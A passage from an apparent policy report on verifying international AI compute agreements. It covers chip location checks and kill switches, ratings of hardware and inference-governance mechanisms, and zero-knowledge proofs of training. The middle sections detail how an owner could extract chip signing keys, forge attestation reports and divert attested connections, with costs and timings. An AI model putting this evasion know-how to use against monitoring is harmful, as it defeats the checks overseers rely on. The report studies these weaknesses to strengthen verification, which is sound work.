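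A country that imported such chips would have to worry that a foreign government might shut down its data centres during a trade dispute, or that a thief might do so with a stolen key. Even the IAEA can't switch off a country's nuclear plants remotely. Ansari concludes that better engineering can't by itself resolve this objection, because the problem is who has that power.

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks in the H20, a less advanced chip that the company sold in China, and asked for explanations and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature, according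 to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

NVIDIA replied publicly within a week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have such features. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and a gift to hackers, and compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He did not object to optional monitoring software that customers install knowingly.

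Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip. In 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the officials' back door, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The case shows that others may be able to use a back door built for one party. It is weaker evidence against a chip that only reports its location, because such a report doesn't let anyone read private data or stop the chip unless the design has another flaw.

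Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had urged companies by 12 August to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may also look for other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement. NVIDIA, this time the Prover, faced the difficulty of proving a negative, because it had to convince China that a chip with billions of transistors contained no hidden function.

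American policy has since moved towards compulsory reporting. NVIDIA now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its location tool, which goes beyond the optional software that Reber defended. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion. The bill would not let the government disable a diverted chip.

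Supporters of the Act present this limit as stronger than it is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as *requiring* one. A later law could add the requirement. Infobae reported that Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Chinese officials would have some reason to see location checks as a first step toward such controls.

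The best reply is to let the Verifier see what the Prover does without being able to stop it. Baker and colleagues describe a licensing system in which the Prover issues its own licences from a small set of known chips, and the Verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The Verifier would learn how many licences the Prover had issued but couldn't refuse any. The Prover could keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first set.

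Open-source designs for a root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would help with the fear of hidden functions because outside experts can inspect them. The buyer would still have to check that the factory built the published design. The chips could also require several governments to approve new software or a shutdown order through threshold signing. If the owner's government must be among them, nobody can disable the chips without its consent.

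These safeguards have drawbacks. A Verifier that can only observe has to rely on sanctions or other pressure after a violation, when the forbidden model may already exist. A government that can veto shutdowns can protect its own cheating, and one with a veto over software can block an urgent repair. In an agreement between rivals, the safeguards are probably still worth having, because neither side is likely to install a switch that the other controls.

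### Mechanisms that chips don't have

The remaining objection is that policy papers discuss operation counters, proofs of training and off-switches as if they were ready to use. In April, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" ones are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

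| Hardware mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable |
| Recognising AI training from hardware activity | Deployable with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Operation counters on chips | Requires R&D |
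| Chip location checks | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Chip registry and trade records | Registry near-term; analysis of trade data deployable |
| Attested workloads in isolated hardware | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training from saved weights | Requires R&D |
| Claims from guarantee processors (flexHEG) | Requires R&D |
| Attestation tied to a licence | Near-term using commercial features; requires R&D against determined attackers |
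| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative |
| Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Refusing access to cloud computing | Deployable |
| Limits on connections between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on the chip |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
| Export controls | Deployable |
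| Compute licensing | Deployable as reporting; requires R&D if chips enforce it |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Deployable in part; near-term as a full system |

Most of the deployable mechanisms are records and administrative controls, which suit a government regulating companies on its own territory. Apart from inspections, the mechanisms that would help most in verifying a treaty are largely unfinished. For example, the H100 already has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. A developer would have a strong motive to tamper with them.

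Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work had begun in April 2026, it would have finished between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can impose new features fairly easily while only a few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari thinks that period could end between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they give a reason to start soon.

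Ansari's September paper looks more encouraging at first. It rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, based on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer their customers.

| Rating in September 2026 | Mechanisms for models in use |
|---|---|
| Deployable (15) | Usage counts; separate counts of reasoning and cached text; records of the region served; customer identity and request logs; signed tool calls; test reports; records of sources; visible reasoning; access controls; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for AI agents; isolated environments for tools; suspension of access |
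| Near-term (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active; attested inference in isolated hardware |
| Requires R&D (2) | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference; a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative (1) | Power and cost monitoring for each request |

Here "deployable" means that a major provider runs the basic technology commercially, not that the technology would withstand cheating. Most of the 15 are records or controls that the provider operates. They work best against ordinary users, and Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate when a state runs the model and wants to deceive the Verifier. Relying on the test reports requires trusting the developer, because none of the providers cryptographically signs its evaluation results.

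The providers do not yet offer the three mechanisms that could best support the June claim. Ansari expects attested inference to take two or three years, and attributes the delay to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. The paper gives five to ten years for certificates on each output and for zero-knowledge proofs, which are still far too slow for frontier models.

These ratings have limits. The April ones are one researcher's reading of public documents, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret. For the September paper, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. Some ratings also age quickly. The April ratings put location checks at only near-term, but by the end of November NVIDIA was making some customers use them, as CBS News reported. That is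 progress in deployment, but it doesn't show that the checks could withstand an owner trying to defeat them.

Defenders accept much of this criticism. Harack and colleagues forecast workable verification within a few years under deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. Their plan keeps the recording hardware outside the AI chips, so chipmakers don't have to redesign their products first. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

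Ansari wants governments to start with what already works by agreeing on standards for chip registries and customer checks while funding research on the rest. Ansari opposes laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built. The European compute threshold avoids that mistake because it relies on reports developers can already make, but a treaty that depended on tamper-proof operation counters would be unenforceable until someone built them.

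## Can a chip keep its signing key from the party that owns it?

Every report that a chip signs about itself depends on a private key inside the chip. Advocates and critics of on-chip reporting mostly agree on what such reports could prove if the key stayed secret, but they disagree about whether it would stay secret, because the chip belongs to the party under suspicion.

The suspected attacker here is the chip's owner, whereas computer security usually protects an owner from outsiders, such as a thief with a stolen phone. The developer in the running example can keep thousands of chips for years, controls the power and software around them, and can destroy as many as it likes while practising attacks. A state can also use its intelligence agencies and chip laboratories, and can order companies on its territory to help. Supporters of on-chip mechanisms acknowledge this problem. O’Gara and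 colleagues list as an open challenge resistance to tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

### What a copied key can do

Suppose the developer has copied the key out of one chip and, in June, is serving a cheaper, untested model. The regulator sends a fresh random number. An ordinary computer writes a report that lists the approved software and the March hash, adds the random number, and signs everything with the copied key. The certificates, signature, random number and measurements all pass the regulator's checks, even though the chip did not produce the report.

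The number of keys that a cheating developer needs depends on what the Verifier accepts. If the Verifier accepts reports signed by any genuine chip, the developer can sign the reports for a whole data centre with one extracted key. If the Verifier has a list of chips and expects a report from each, the developer needs the key of every chip whose work it wants to misreport. It would need 2,500 keys to disguise the work of a quarter of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example. The effort and money needed to extract each extra key therefore matter as much as whether anyone can extract one.

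### Software attacks and leaked keys

Many computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores keys and boot measurements. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM in 2020, although it had a high security certification. Signing time depended slightly on a secret number used in the signature, and this leaked enough information to recover the private key without opening the machine.

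Secure boot has also failed in products from Apple, SpaceX, NVIDIA and makers of Android phones. These failures typically let a device run software that its manufacturer never approved. If that software takes over early enough in the start-up, it can have the chip sign false measurements, so the owner doesn't need to copy the key.

Some failures involve the manufacturer's keys instead of the chip's. In March 2025 Google researchers showed they could forge updates to the low-level instructions of AMD processors. Bryant (2026) explains in *Breaking the Root of Trust* that AMD's check relied on a secret key shared across processors, and that four generations used an example key printed in a NIST publication. Hackers have also stolen code-signing certificates from NVIDIA, in 2022, which criminals then used to sign malware, and in 2023 hackers leaked firmware-signing keys from MSI, a computer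 maker. A leak like this can affect every device that trusts the key, and exploiting it takes no skill with hardware.

Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. A newer count by Intel (2026), for 2023 to 2025, covers only confidential-computing firmware and lists 55 vulnerabilities for AMD (the repeated 55 is a coincidence) and 31 for Intel. Outsiders found 19 of AMD's and five of Intel's. These counts show that new flaws keep turning up in the features a Verifier would rely on. They are a poor way to rank the two companies, because Intel competes with AMD and a company that looks harder finds more flaws.

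Flaws can also stay hidden for a long time. According to Bryant, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2024 affected AMD processors going back to 2006. A state that found such a flaw first could have used it for years.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on the encrypted memory that confidential computing relies on. Each uses a small device fitted between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported WireTap, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attack of the same name.

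| Attack | Intel server processors affected | Equipment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Third-generation Xeon | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, which may expose signing keys |
| WireTap | Third-generation Xeon | Second-hand electronics | A signing key from a machine with fully trusted status |
| TEE.fail | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 | Under $1,000 | Signing keys from fully updated machines, and false reports that passed as genuine |

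TEE.fail also broke protections on AMD's recent server processors. Chuang and colleagues cut the cost of this type of equipment by more than 99%, from the roughly $170,000 estimated in earlier research.

All three attacks require physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system. These requirements are serious obstacles for an intruder in someone else's data centre, but not for an owner, who already has the machine and controls its operating system.

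WireTap took up to 45 minutes to extract a key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. If a server holds eight AI chips, the 2,500 chips that the developer wants to misreport would fill about 313 servers. At 45 minutes per server, one technician could extract the keys in about six weeks.

These attacks took keys from the servers' main processors, not from AI chips, but current confidential computing for AI relies on both. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. They could also present a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

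Intel has indicated that no update can repair the memory encryption in existing processors. To expand the protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, Intel adopted a weaker form of encryption than its earlier chips for personal computers had used. Large AI models need too much memory to go back to the smaller, stronger version.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for these attacks because physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. This is reasonable for products designed for data centres whose operators guard the building and don't want to attack their own machines, but it excludes the attacker a Verifier worries about, which is the operator itself.

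RAND's guide repeats a stronger claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". A government that based rules on this claim would be relying on a guarantee that Intel and AMD do not give. Bryant writes in an article for Intel that outsiders have found no breaks in confidential-computing isolation on Intel's latest platforms. Since TEE.fail worked on Xeon 6, this is true only if physical attacks are excluded.

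Some academic designs have the same gap. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting to the properties of large models, assumes that the processor and the H100 are trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

### Results on GPUs in 2026

NVIDIA says each of its Blackwell GPUs has a private signing key, fused in at the factory and never exposed to software, firmware or the server. The GPU attacks published in 2026 did not extract this key, but some bypassed other protections.

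*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a software attack on a workstation GPU that needed no special equipment. A program with permission to run on the GPU read private keys belonging to another program, and the researchers tested the attack on 1,000 key exchanges. This is a Rowhammer attack, in which a program corrupts memory that it has no permission to change. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as a defence, but Amir (2026) reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that a newer attack, GPUThor, cast doubt on that advice in September. The keys stolen in *GPUBreach* were in the GPU's ordinary memory, where programs keep their data, so the result doesn't contradict NVIDIA's statement about the fused key.

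The same month, Krohn (2026) announced in *FACEB13D exploit* that hackers had unlocked the full performance of the CMP 170HX, an NVIDIA card sold with severe limits on its speed and memory. The card can now perform 2 × 10^14 operations a second and use 64 GB of memory. This case is closer to the Verifier's problem, because the owners removed a restriction the manufacturer had built in. A Verifier that relied on the card's advertised speed would have underestimated the maximum amount of training it could do.

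An attacker may not need a key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to an attested machine. An attacker could let a client check a genuine machine and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In a secret test of a model, the tester might approve one machine and unknowingly send the test questions to a compromised one.

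Nobody has publicly extracted a key from an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, but this is only weak evidence that the keys are secure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so there may be no public extraction simply because few researchers have been able to examine it properly.

### Designers and factories

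The key may leak before the owner receives the chip. If the factory installs the key, someone there could keep a copy. The chip's designer can also normally sign new firmware, including firmware that produces false reports, and its government might order it to sign such firmware.

Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the claimed design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so the Verifier could save time by using many copies of a chip and stripping each down to a different layer. It would also have to search the design for hidden functions. These checks might still miss the tampering with trace impurities described earlier, and they would miss a copied key, because copying a key doesn't change the chip.

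Secretly altering a chip's design is not easy either. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change normally needs several levels of approval, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many employees, any of whom might reveal it.

### Better chips

The best evidence for the defenders comes from phones. Their owners also have the device in hand, and many have wanted to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Breaking the secure boot of iPhones was common in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date. This shows that a company can make such attacks much harder with sustained work. It is weaker evidence about secret methods or about a state with a laboratory, and a successful attack on a phone is usually worth far less than concealing a frontier training run.

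Several security experts told Baker and colleagues that AI chips would be safer with a separate region dedicated to security. NVIDIA's GPUs instead use a processor with broader duties. A smaller component with less code has fewer places for mistakes. But one of those experts also said that researchers had broken every security module of this type they had got hold of. The TPM that failed in 2020 was also a specialised security component.

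Open-source roots of trust may also get more testing. One hardware-security laboratory reportedly does 90% of its attack testing on open-source systems because they are easier to study. A Verifier would still have to confirm that the published component controls the chip and isn't a decoy.

Another idea is to avoid storing the key. Tiny manufacturing differences make some memory cells tend to start up as 0 and others as 1. A chip can rebuild its key from this pattern each time it starts, so an attacker who examines it with the power off finds no stored key. The factory also doesn't have to supply one. However, the key exists while the chip is signing, so an attack on the running chip could still expose it.

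*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) also uses physical variation, but it identifies a GPU by small differences in timing, without a key from the vendor. This would help a Verifier who distrusts NVIDIA's certificates, but the owner can measure the same timings and might try to imitate them.

### Seals, inspections and revocation

Since the physical attacks require someone to open the server, a Verifier could put servers in tamper-evident enclosures and inspect a random sample of them. Cameras could record the rest. The IAEA already uses tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site.

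The 10,000 chips in the example fill 1,250 servers. As with false records, if the developer has opened a quarter of the servers, 11 random inspections are about 96% likely to find at least one of them. But if the Verifier accepts reports from any genuine machine, the developer needs to open only one server, and 100 inspections would have an 8% chance of finding it. Random inspection therefore works much better when each report has to come from a particular machine on a list. Chuang and colleagues say that some companies are already introducing lists of processors known to be in secure places.

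Seals can't reveal a software attack, or a key that someone copied before the Verifier sealed the server. An owner with enough time might also learn to open an enclosure and restore it so well that inspectors can't tell. If the owner says a chip broke and was scrapped, the Verifier needs to see its remains.

Revocation helps only if the Verifier discovers that a key has leaked, which it may never do. If the flaw is in every chip's hardware, revoking all the keys would also disqualify honest owners' chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

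This combination could work fairly well against a company. A domestic regulator can require up-to-date firmware, keep a register of the chips, seal the servers and inspect without notice. To cheat, the company would have to involve technicians who might report it, and it would risk prosecution each time it opened a server. The chip only has to make cheating slow and conspicuous enough for the other checks to catch it.

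A state has more ways around these measures. It can secretly develop an attack using chips it never declared, delay inspectors at the gate, and protect its technicians from prosecution. If it controls the designer or the factory, it may have the keys before the chips are installed. Better chips and revocation would then make cheating harder, but a Verifier could not safely rely on them. Continuous camera coverage, inspection of random samples and control of the hardware supply would help more, because they don't depend on a secret the state holds.

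### Moving the secret to a simpler device

For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose moving verification onto separate devices, such as the network taps described earlier. The Verifier can choose who supplies the devices, the devices don't have to compete on speed, and fixing a flaw would require replacing the device instead of the AI chip.

A tap in the Prover's building still has a signing key that the Prover might extract, and specialised security devices have a poor record too. But a tap is easier to inspect than an AI chip, and a Verifier can destroy some taps to check them. The computers that later analyse the data can stay under the Verifier's guard, so the Prover never has physical access to their keys. Against a state, this approach is more promising than securing a complex AI chip, although it requires the intrusive facilities that on-chip reporting was supposed to avoid.

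### What would settle the question

Most of the public evidence comes from small academic teams attacking whatever hardware they could afford. Intel has invited some stronger tests of its confidential computing, including a nine-month review by Google in 2022 and Microsoft's examination of 29 lines of attack in 2024, but it considers physical attacks out of scope. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, NVIDIA said it had no programme that paid people for reporting flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely paid more than $100,000. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips in the example cost $300 million, so a cheating developer could spend far more on an attack than researchers could earn by reporting one.

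A better test would be to pay several leading laboratories to attack production AI chips, bought on the open market so that the manufacturer couldn't choose them. The laboratories would have the design documents, unlimited physical access and perhaps a year. To succeed, a team would have to produce a false report that passes the normal checks. Inspectors would then try to identify the attacked chips. The team would also repeat the attack on fresh chips to measure the cost of extracting each additional key.

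If a laboratory could forge reports for $1,000 a chip and leave no marks, the design would be unfit for use even against companies. If extracting each key took months and ruined several chips, forging reports for 2,500 chips would be impractical for almost any company. If every laboratory failed, that would be much stronger evidence of security than exists today, but a state with more money and time might still succeed.

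Rival governments could run similar tests in secret on chips drawn at random from the other side's data centres. Each would then have evidence it trusted without sharing its methods. A government that found a flaw might keep quiet and exploit it on its own chips, so its willingness to rely on the chips in an agreement would not show that they were secure.

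## Are zero-knowledge proofs fast and sound enough for frontier AI?

Zero-knowledge proofs let the Verifier avoid trusting the Prover's chips, but only if the Prover can practically generate them and false statements fail the check. Both conditions are in doubt for frontier models, although generating the proofs looks less impractical than it did in 2024.

### Proving times from 2024 to 2026

ZKML, a system from 2024, took about an hour to prove one result from a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. In the same year, zkLLM took just under 15 minutes on one A100 to prove a forward pass, which is one run of a text through a model. The model had 13 billion weights and the text had 2,048 tokens. In 2026, VeriLoRA extended such proofs to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the weights themselves unchanged. One step on a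 model with 13 billion weights took about 250 seconds to prove, also on one A100.

Xia and colleagues also list newer results in their November 2026 analysis of where the time is spent. The times are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in security level, rounding and hardware.

| System | What it proved | Hardware | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT (2025) | One pass through GPT-2 | Server processor | 21.8 seconds |
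| VFT (2025) | One LoRA step, model size not given | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| zkAgent (2026) | 512 tokens with GPT-2 | Server processor | About 0.3 seconds per token |
| DeepProve (2026) | Whole answers from GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Server processor | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve (2026) | Whole answers from Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Server processor | 86 tokens a minute |
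| Attestable (2026) | Text from Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | One H100 | 53 tokens a second |

The company Attestable has by far the fastest prover, which takes about 0.019 seconds per token. zkLLM takes 0.39 seconds, though on a smaller model and an older chip. Attestable's speed probably comes partly from proving calculations that use 8-bit whole numbers, which AI chips multiply very quickly.

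Wang generated proofs for separate parts of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, on a workstation CPU. Proving one matrix product of about 88 million multiplications took nearly 57 hours. About 95% of that time went to proofs about the weights, which Wang says can be reused for later answers. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 result of 150 seconds per token for a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights on a single CPU core. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take more than 41 hours.

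The developer in the running example serves a model with 405 billion weights. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one A100 would need about seven hours to prove each answer. Proving a million answers a day would take about 290,000 A100s running around the clock. At Attestable's speed, scaled the same way, proving a million 1,000-token answers a day would take about 2,900 H100s, which a large company could afford.

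If the regulator challenges only 300 random answers, even zkLLM is fast enough. The proofs would take about 2,100 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,200 at $2 an hour. These estimates are rough extrapolations, and nobody has published a proof of a complete answer from a model that large. But the estimates suggest that cost is no longer the main obstacle to spot checks on the June claim.

### Where the time goes

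Xia and colleagues also ran six provers themselves. Proving one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Proving a forward pass through one layer of a model of the same size with zkLLM took about 250 times as long as computing it.

AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The Prover also has to commit to every intermediate value, and these far outnumber the weights. Proving the LoRA step allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80 GB chip only because the Prover handles one layer at a time.

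A proof can fail because the hardware runs out of memory. The same step on a model with 13 billion weights didn't fit on a 40 GB chip but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB one. DeepProve used 260 GB of the server's main memory to prove a 1,024-token prompt on a model with only 270 million weights. Xia and colleagues couldn't get DeepProve to run a 7-billion-weight model in any configuration they tried.

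No single improvement would fix the slowness, because the slowest part varies with the proof system and the length of the text. Four successive software changes to zkLLM reduced its time for one layer only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds, because some of them made it slower. Specialized chips might help, but of the 20 accelerator designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had results on neural networks, and those networks were all small by current standards.

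A served model's weights don't change, which might allow faster proofs. In the LoRA tests, the part of the proof that concerned the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. A prover that handled many requests together might be able to spread that time across them.

### What it would cost to prove a whole training run

Training is much harder to prove than the answer to a customer's question, because a frontier run has perhaps 100,000 steps and each processes far more text. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. If cost rises in proportion, a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove. Proving a 30-day run on the same chips would take about 41,000 years.

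Xia and colleagues measured a lower ratio for LoRA. At 11,100 times the cost of training, proving would cost about $1.1 trillion. Provers would have to become about 100,000 times more efficient to bring the overhead down to 10%.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes one of the less compute-intensive audits mentioned earlier, which test the finished model and so can't show how much compute went into it. Its prototype took 131 seconds on one A100 to prove the operations it covers for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens.

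### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

In the earlier rounding example, a chip with three significant digits added 1000, 4 and 4 and got 1000 or 1010, depending on the order. A proof system normally works in a finite field, where addition is exact, so it would accept only 1008.

Most provers therefore use the rounded, whole-number version of the model described earlier. This is acceptable for inference, but the conversion can make the model much larger and change its behaviour. Wang's conversion increased DeepSeek-V3 from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proved the outputs of reward models, which score other models' answers and are often used in training. The converted models agreed with the originals about which of two answers was better 93.5–99% of the time.

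For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that conversion defeats the purpose, because the Verifier wants to know what the GPUs actually did. The mismatch would disappear if frontier developers trained entirely in 8-bit whole numbers, but none currently does.

The alternative is to put the rounding into the equations. Suppose a chip that keeps three digits multiplies 123 by 456 and gets 56,100. The exact product is 56,088. Using exact whole-number arithmetic, the proof can show that 123 × 456 = 561 × 100 − 12 and that 12 is less than half of 100, so the chip rounded correctly. For the formats that GPUs use, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition would take about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

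Rounding rules out Freivalds' test, a shortcut for checking matrix products. The test compares two calculations that should agree exactly, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make an honest result fail. Checking every entry separately would take far too much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore check 4,605 random entries of each product, which reduces the checking work for a training step by a factor of roughly 100,000.

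If 1% of a product's entries are wrong, the chance that the check misses them all is about 1 in 10^20. But one product in the example has 33.5 million entries, and if only one were wrong, the check would find it about 0.014% of the time. This guarantee is much weaker than the soundness of an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, though a developer would find it hard to hide a large amount of extra training in a few wrong entries.

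### Can the architecture stay secret?

A proof can hide the weights, but the Verifier normally has to know which calculation the proof covers. Balan and colleagues conclude that proofs of training do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking procedure essentially contains it. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues also count revealing the architecture as a drawback.

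Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid this with a zero-knowledge virtual machine. They would publish one general checking program, which reads a description of the model's architecture and training procedure as a private input. The auditor would see only a hash of the description. The same program would work for a small prototype and for a frontier model, so it would reveal little about either. The auditor could still work out the model's approximate size and number of layers.

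The two sides are mostly discussing different designs. Balan and colleagues are right about a proof written for one known training algorithm, and a general program with a private description is a plausible way to avoid the problem they raise. But that design makes the checking program more important, because the auditor can't read the description to check that it makes sense. If the program accepts a description that undercounts the operations, every later proof will contain the same error.

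### Proving a few steps of a run

The main idea of the June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang is to record the whole run but prove only small parts of it. For the developer in the example, it would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to its architecture and training procedure, its data and its random starting weights. It also commits to a limit, such as 10^25 operations.
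2. The auditor picks random items from the data. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and link them in a hash chain. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
4. The auditor signs the latest entry in the chain, which fixes everything before it, and only then reveals which steps, layers and values it wants to check.
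5. The developer reloads the stored weights, repeats the chosen work on its GPUs, and feeds the results to the virtual machine as private inputs.
6. The virtual machine proves that these values match the Merkle roots and the tapped traffic, and that the sampled calculations are correct. The final proof is about 200 kB.

The virtual machine only checks results that the GPUs supply, which takes much less computation than repeating the training calculation. Each proof also includes a running total of operations, calculated from the private description, and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

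Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the extra cost during training at 2–10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this pays for making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, and hashing adds another 0.5–1.5%. They calculate the cost of proving separately, assuming 1,024 GPUs at $2 an hour each:

| Part of the run checked | Proving time | Cost of one proof | Number in a suggested audit |
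|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The whole audit would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. If the regulator cares only about the compute threshold, an estimated $15,000–25,000 would be enough, because the obvious ways of cheating leave large traces. Extra training steps, for example, would show up at the tap as extra traffic.

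Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate. The comparison is a little unfair because that estimate was for proving an entire run, while their saving comes mainly from leaving most of the run unproved, as in any other sampling scheme. By their figures, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training, and even those proofs would check only samples of each matrix product.

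The scheme also gives up part of the appeal of zero-knowledge proofs, because the Verifier has to trust a device in the developer's building. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent record of training that never happened. The scheme no longer needs the sealed facility, however, because the weights and data stay on the developer's own machines.

### What nobody has measured yet

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues timed repeatable training on a model with 7 billion weights, but they calculated the proving times from assumed speeds, which they admit may be optimistic. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by around the middle of 2029.

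The riskiest part is proving backpropagation, the step in training that calculates how to adjust the weights. According to the proposal, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. The target is a modest model with one million weights, but if such a proof turned out to be impossible, the whole protocol would need a redesign.

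The design also doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, are both mixture-of-experts models. To cover these models, the record would have to include which sub-networks handled each token. Wang has proved this kind of selection for DeepSeek-V3, but only for inference, and it took 2,447 seconds for 24 tokens.

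Reinforcement learning isn't covered either. Much of its data doesn't exist in advance, so the developer would instead have to commit to the random numbers behind each of the model's attempts. Runs spread over several data centres would need taps on links that different companies control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all of these as additions to the design, but a developer could avoid the audit by using the methods it leaves out, which many frontier developers already use for other reasons.

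### False statements that passed

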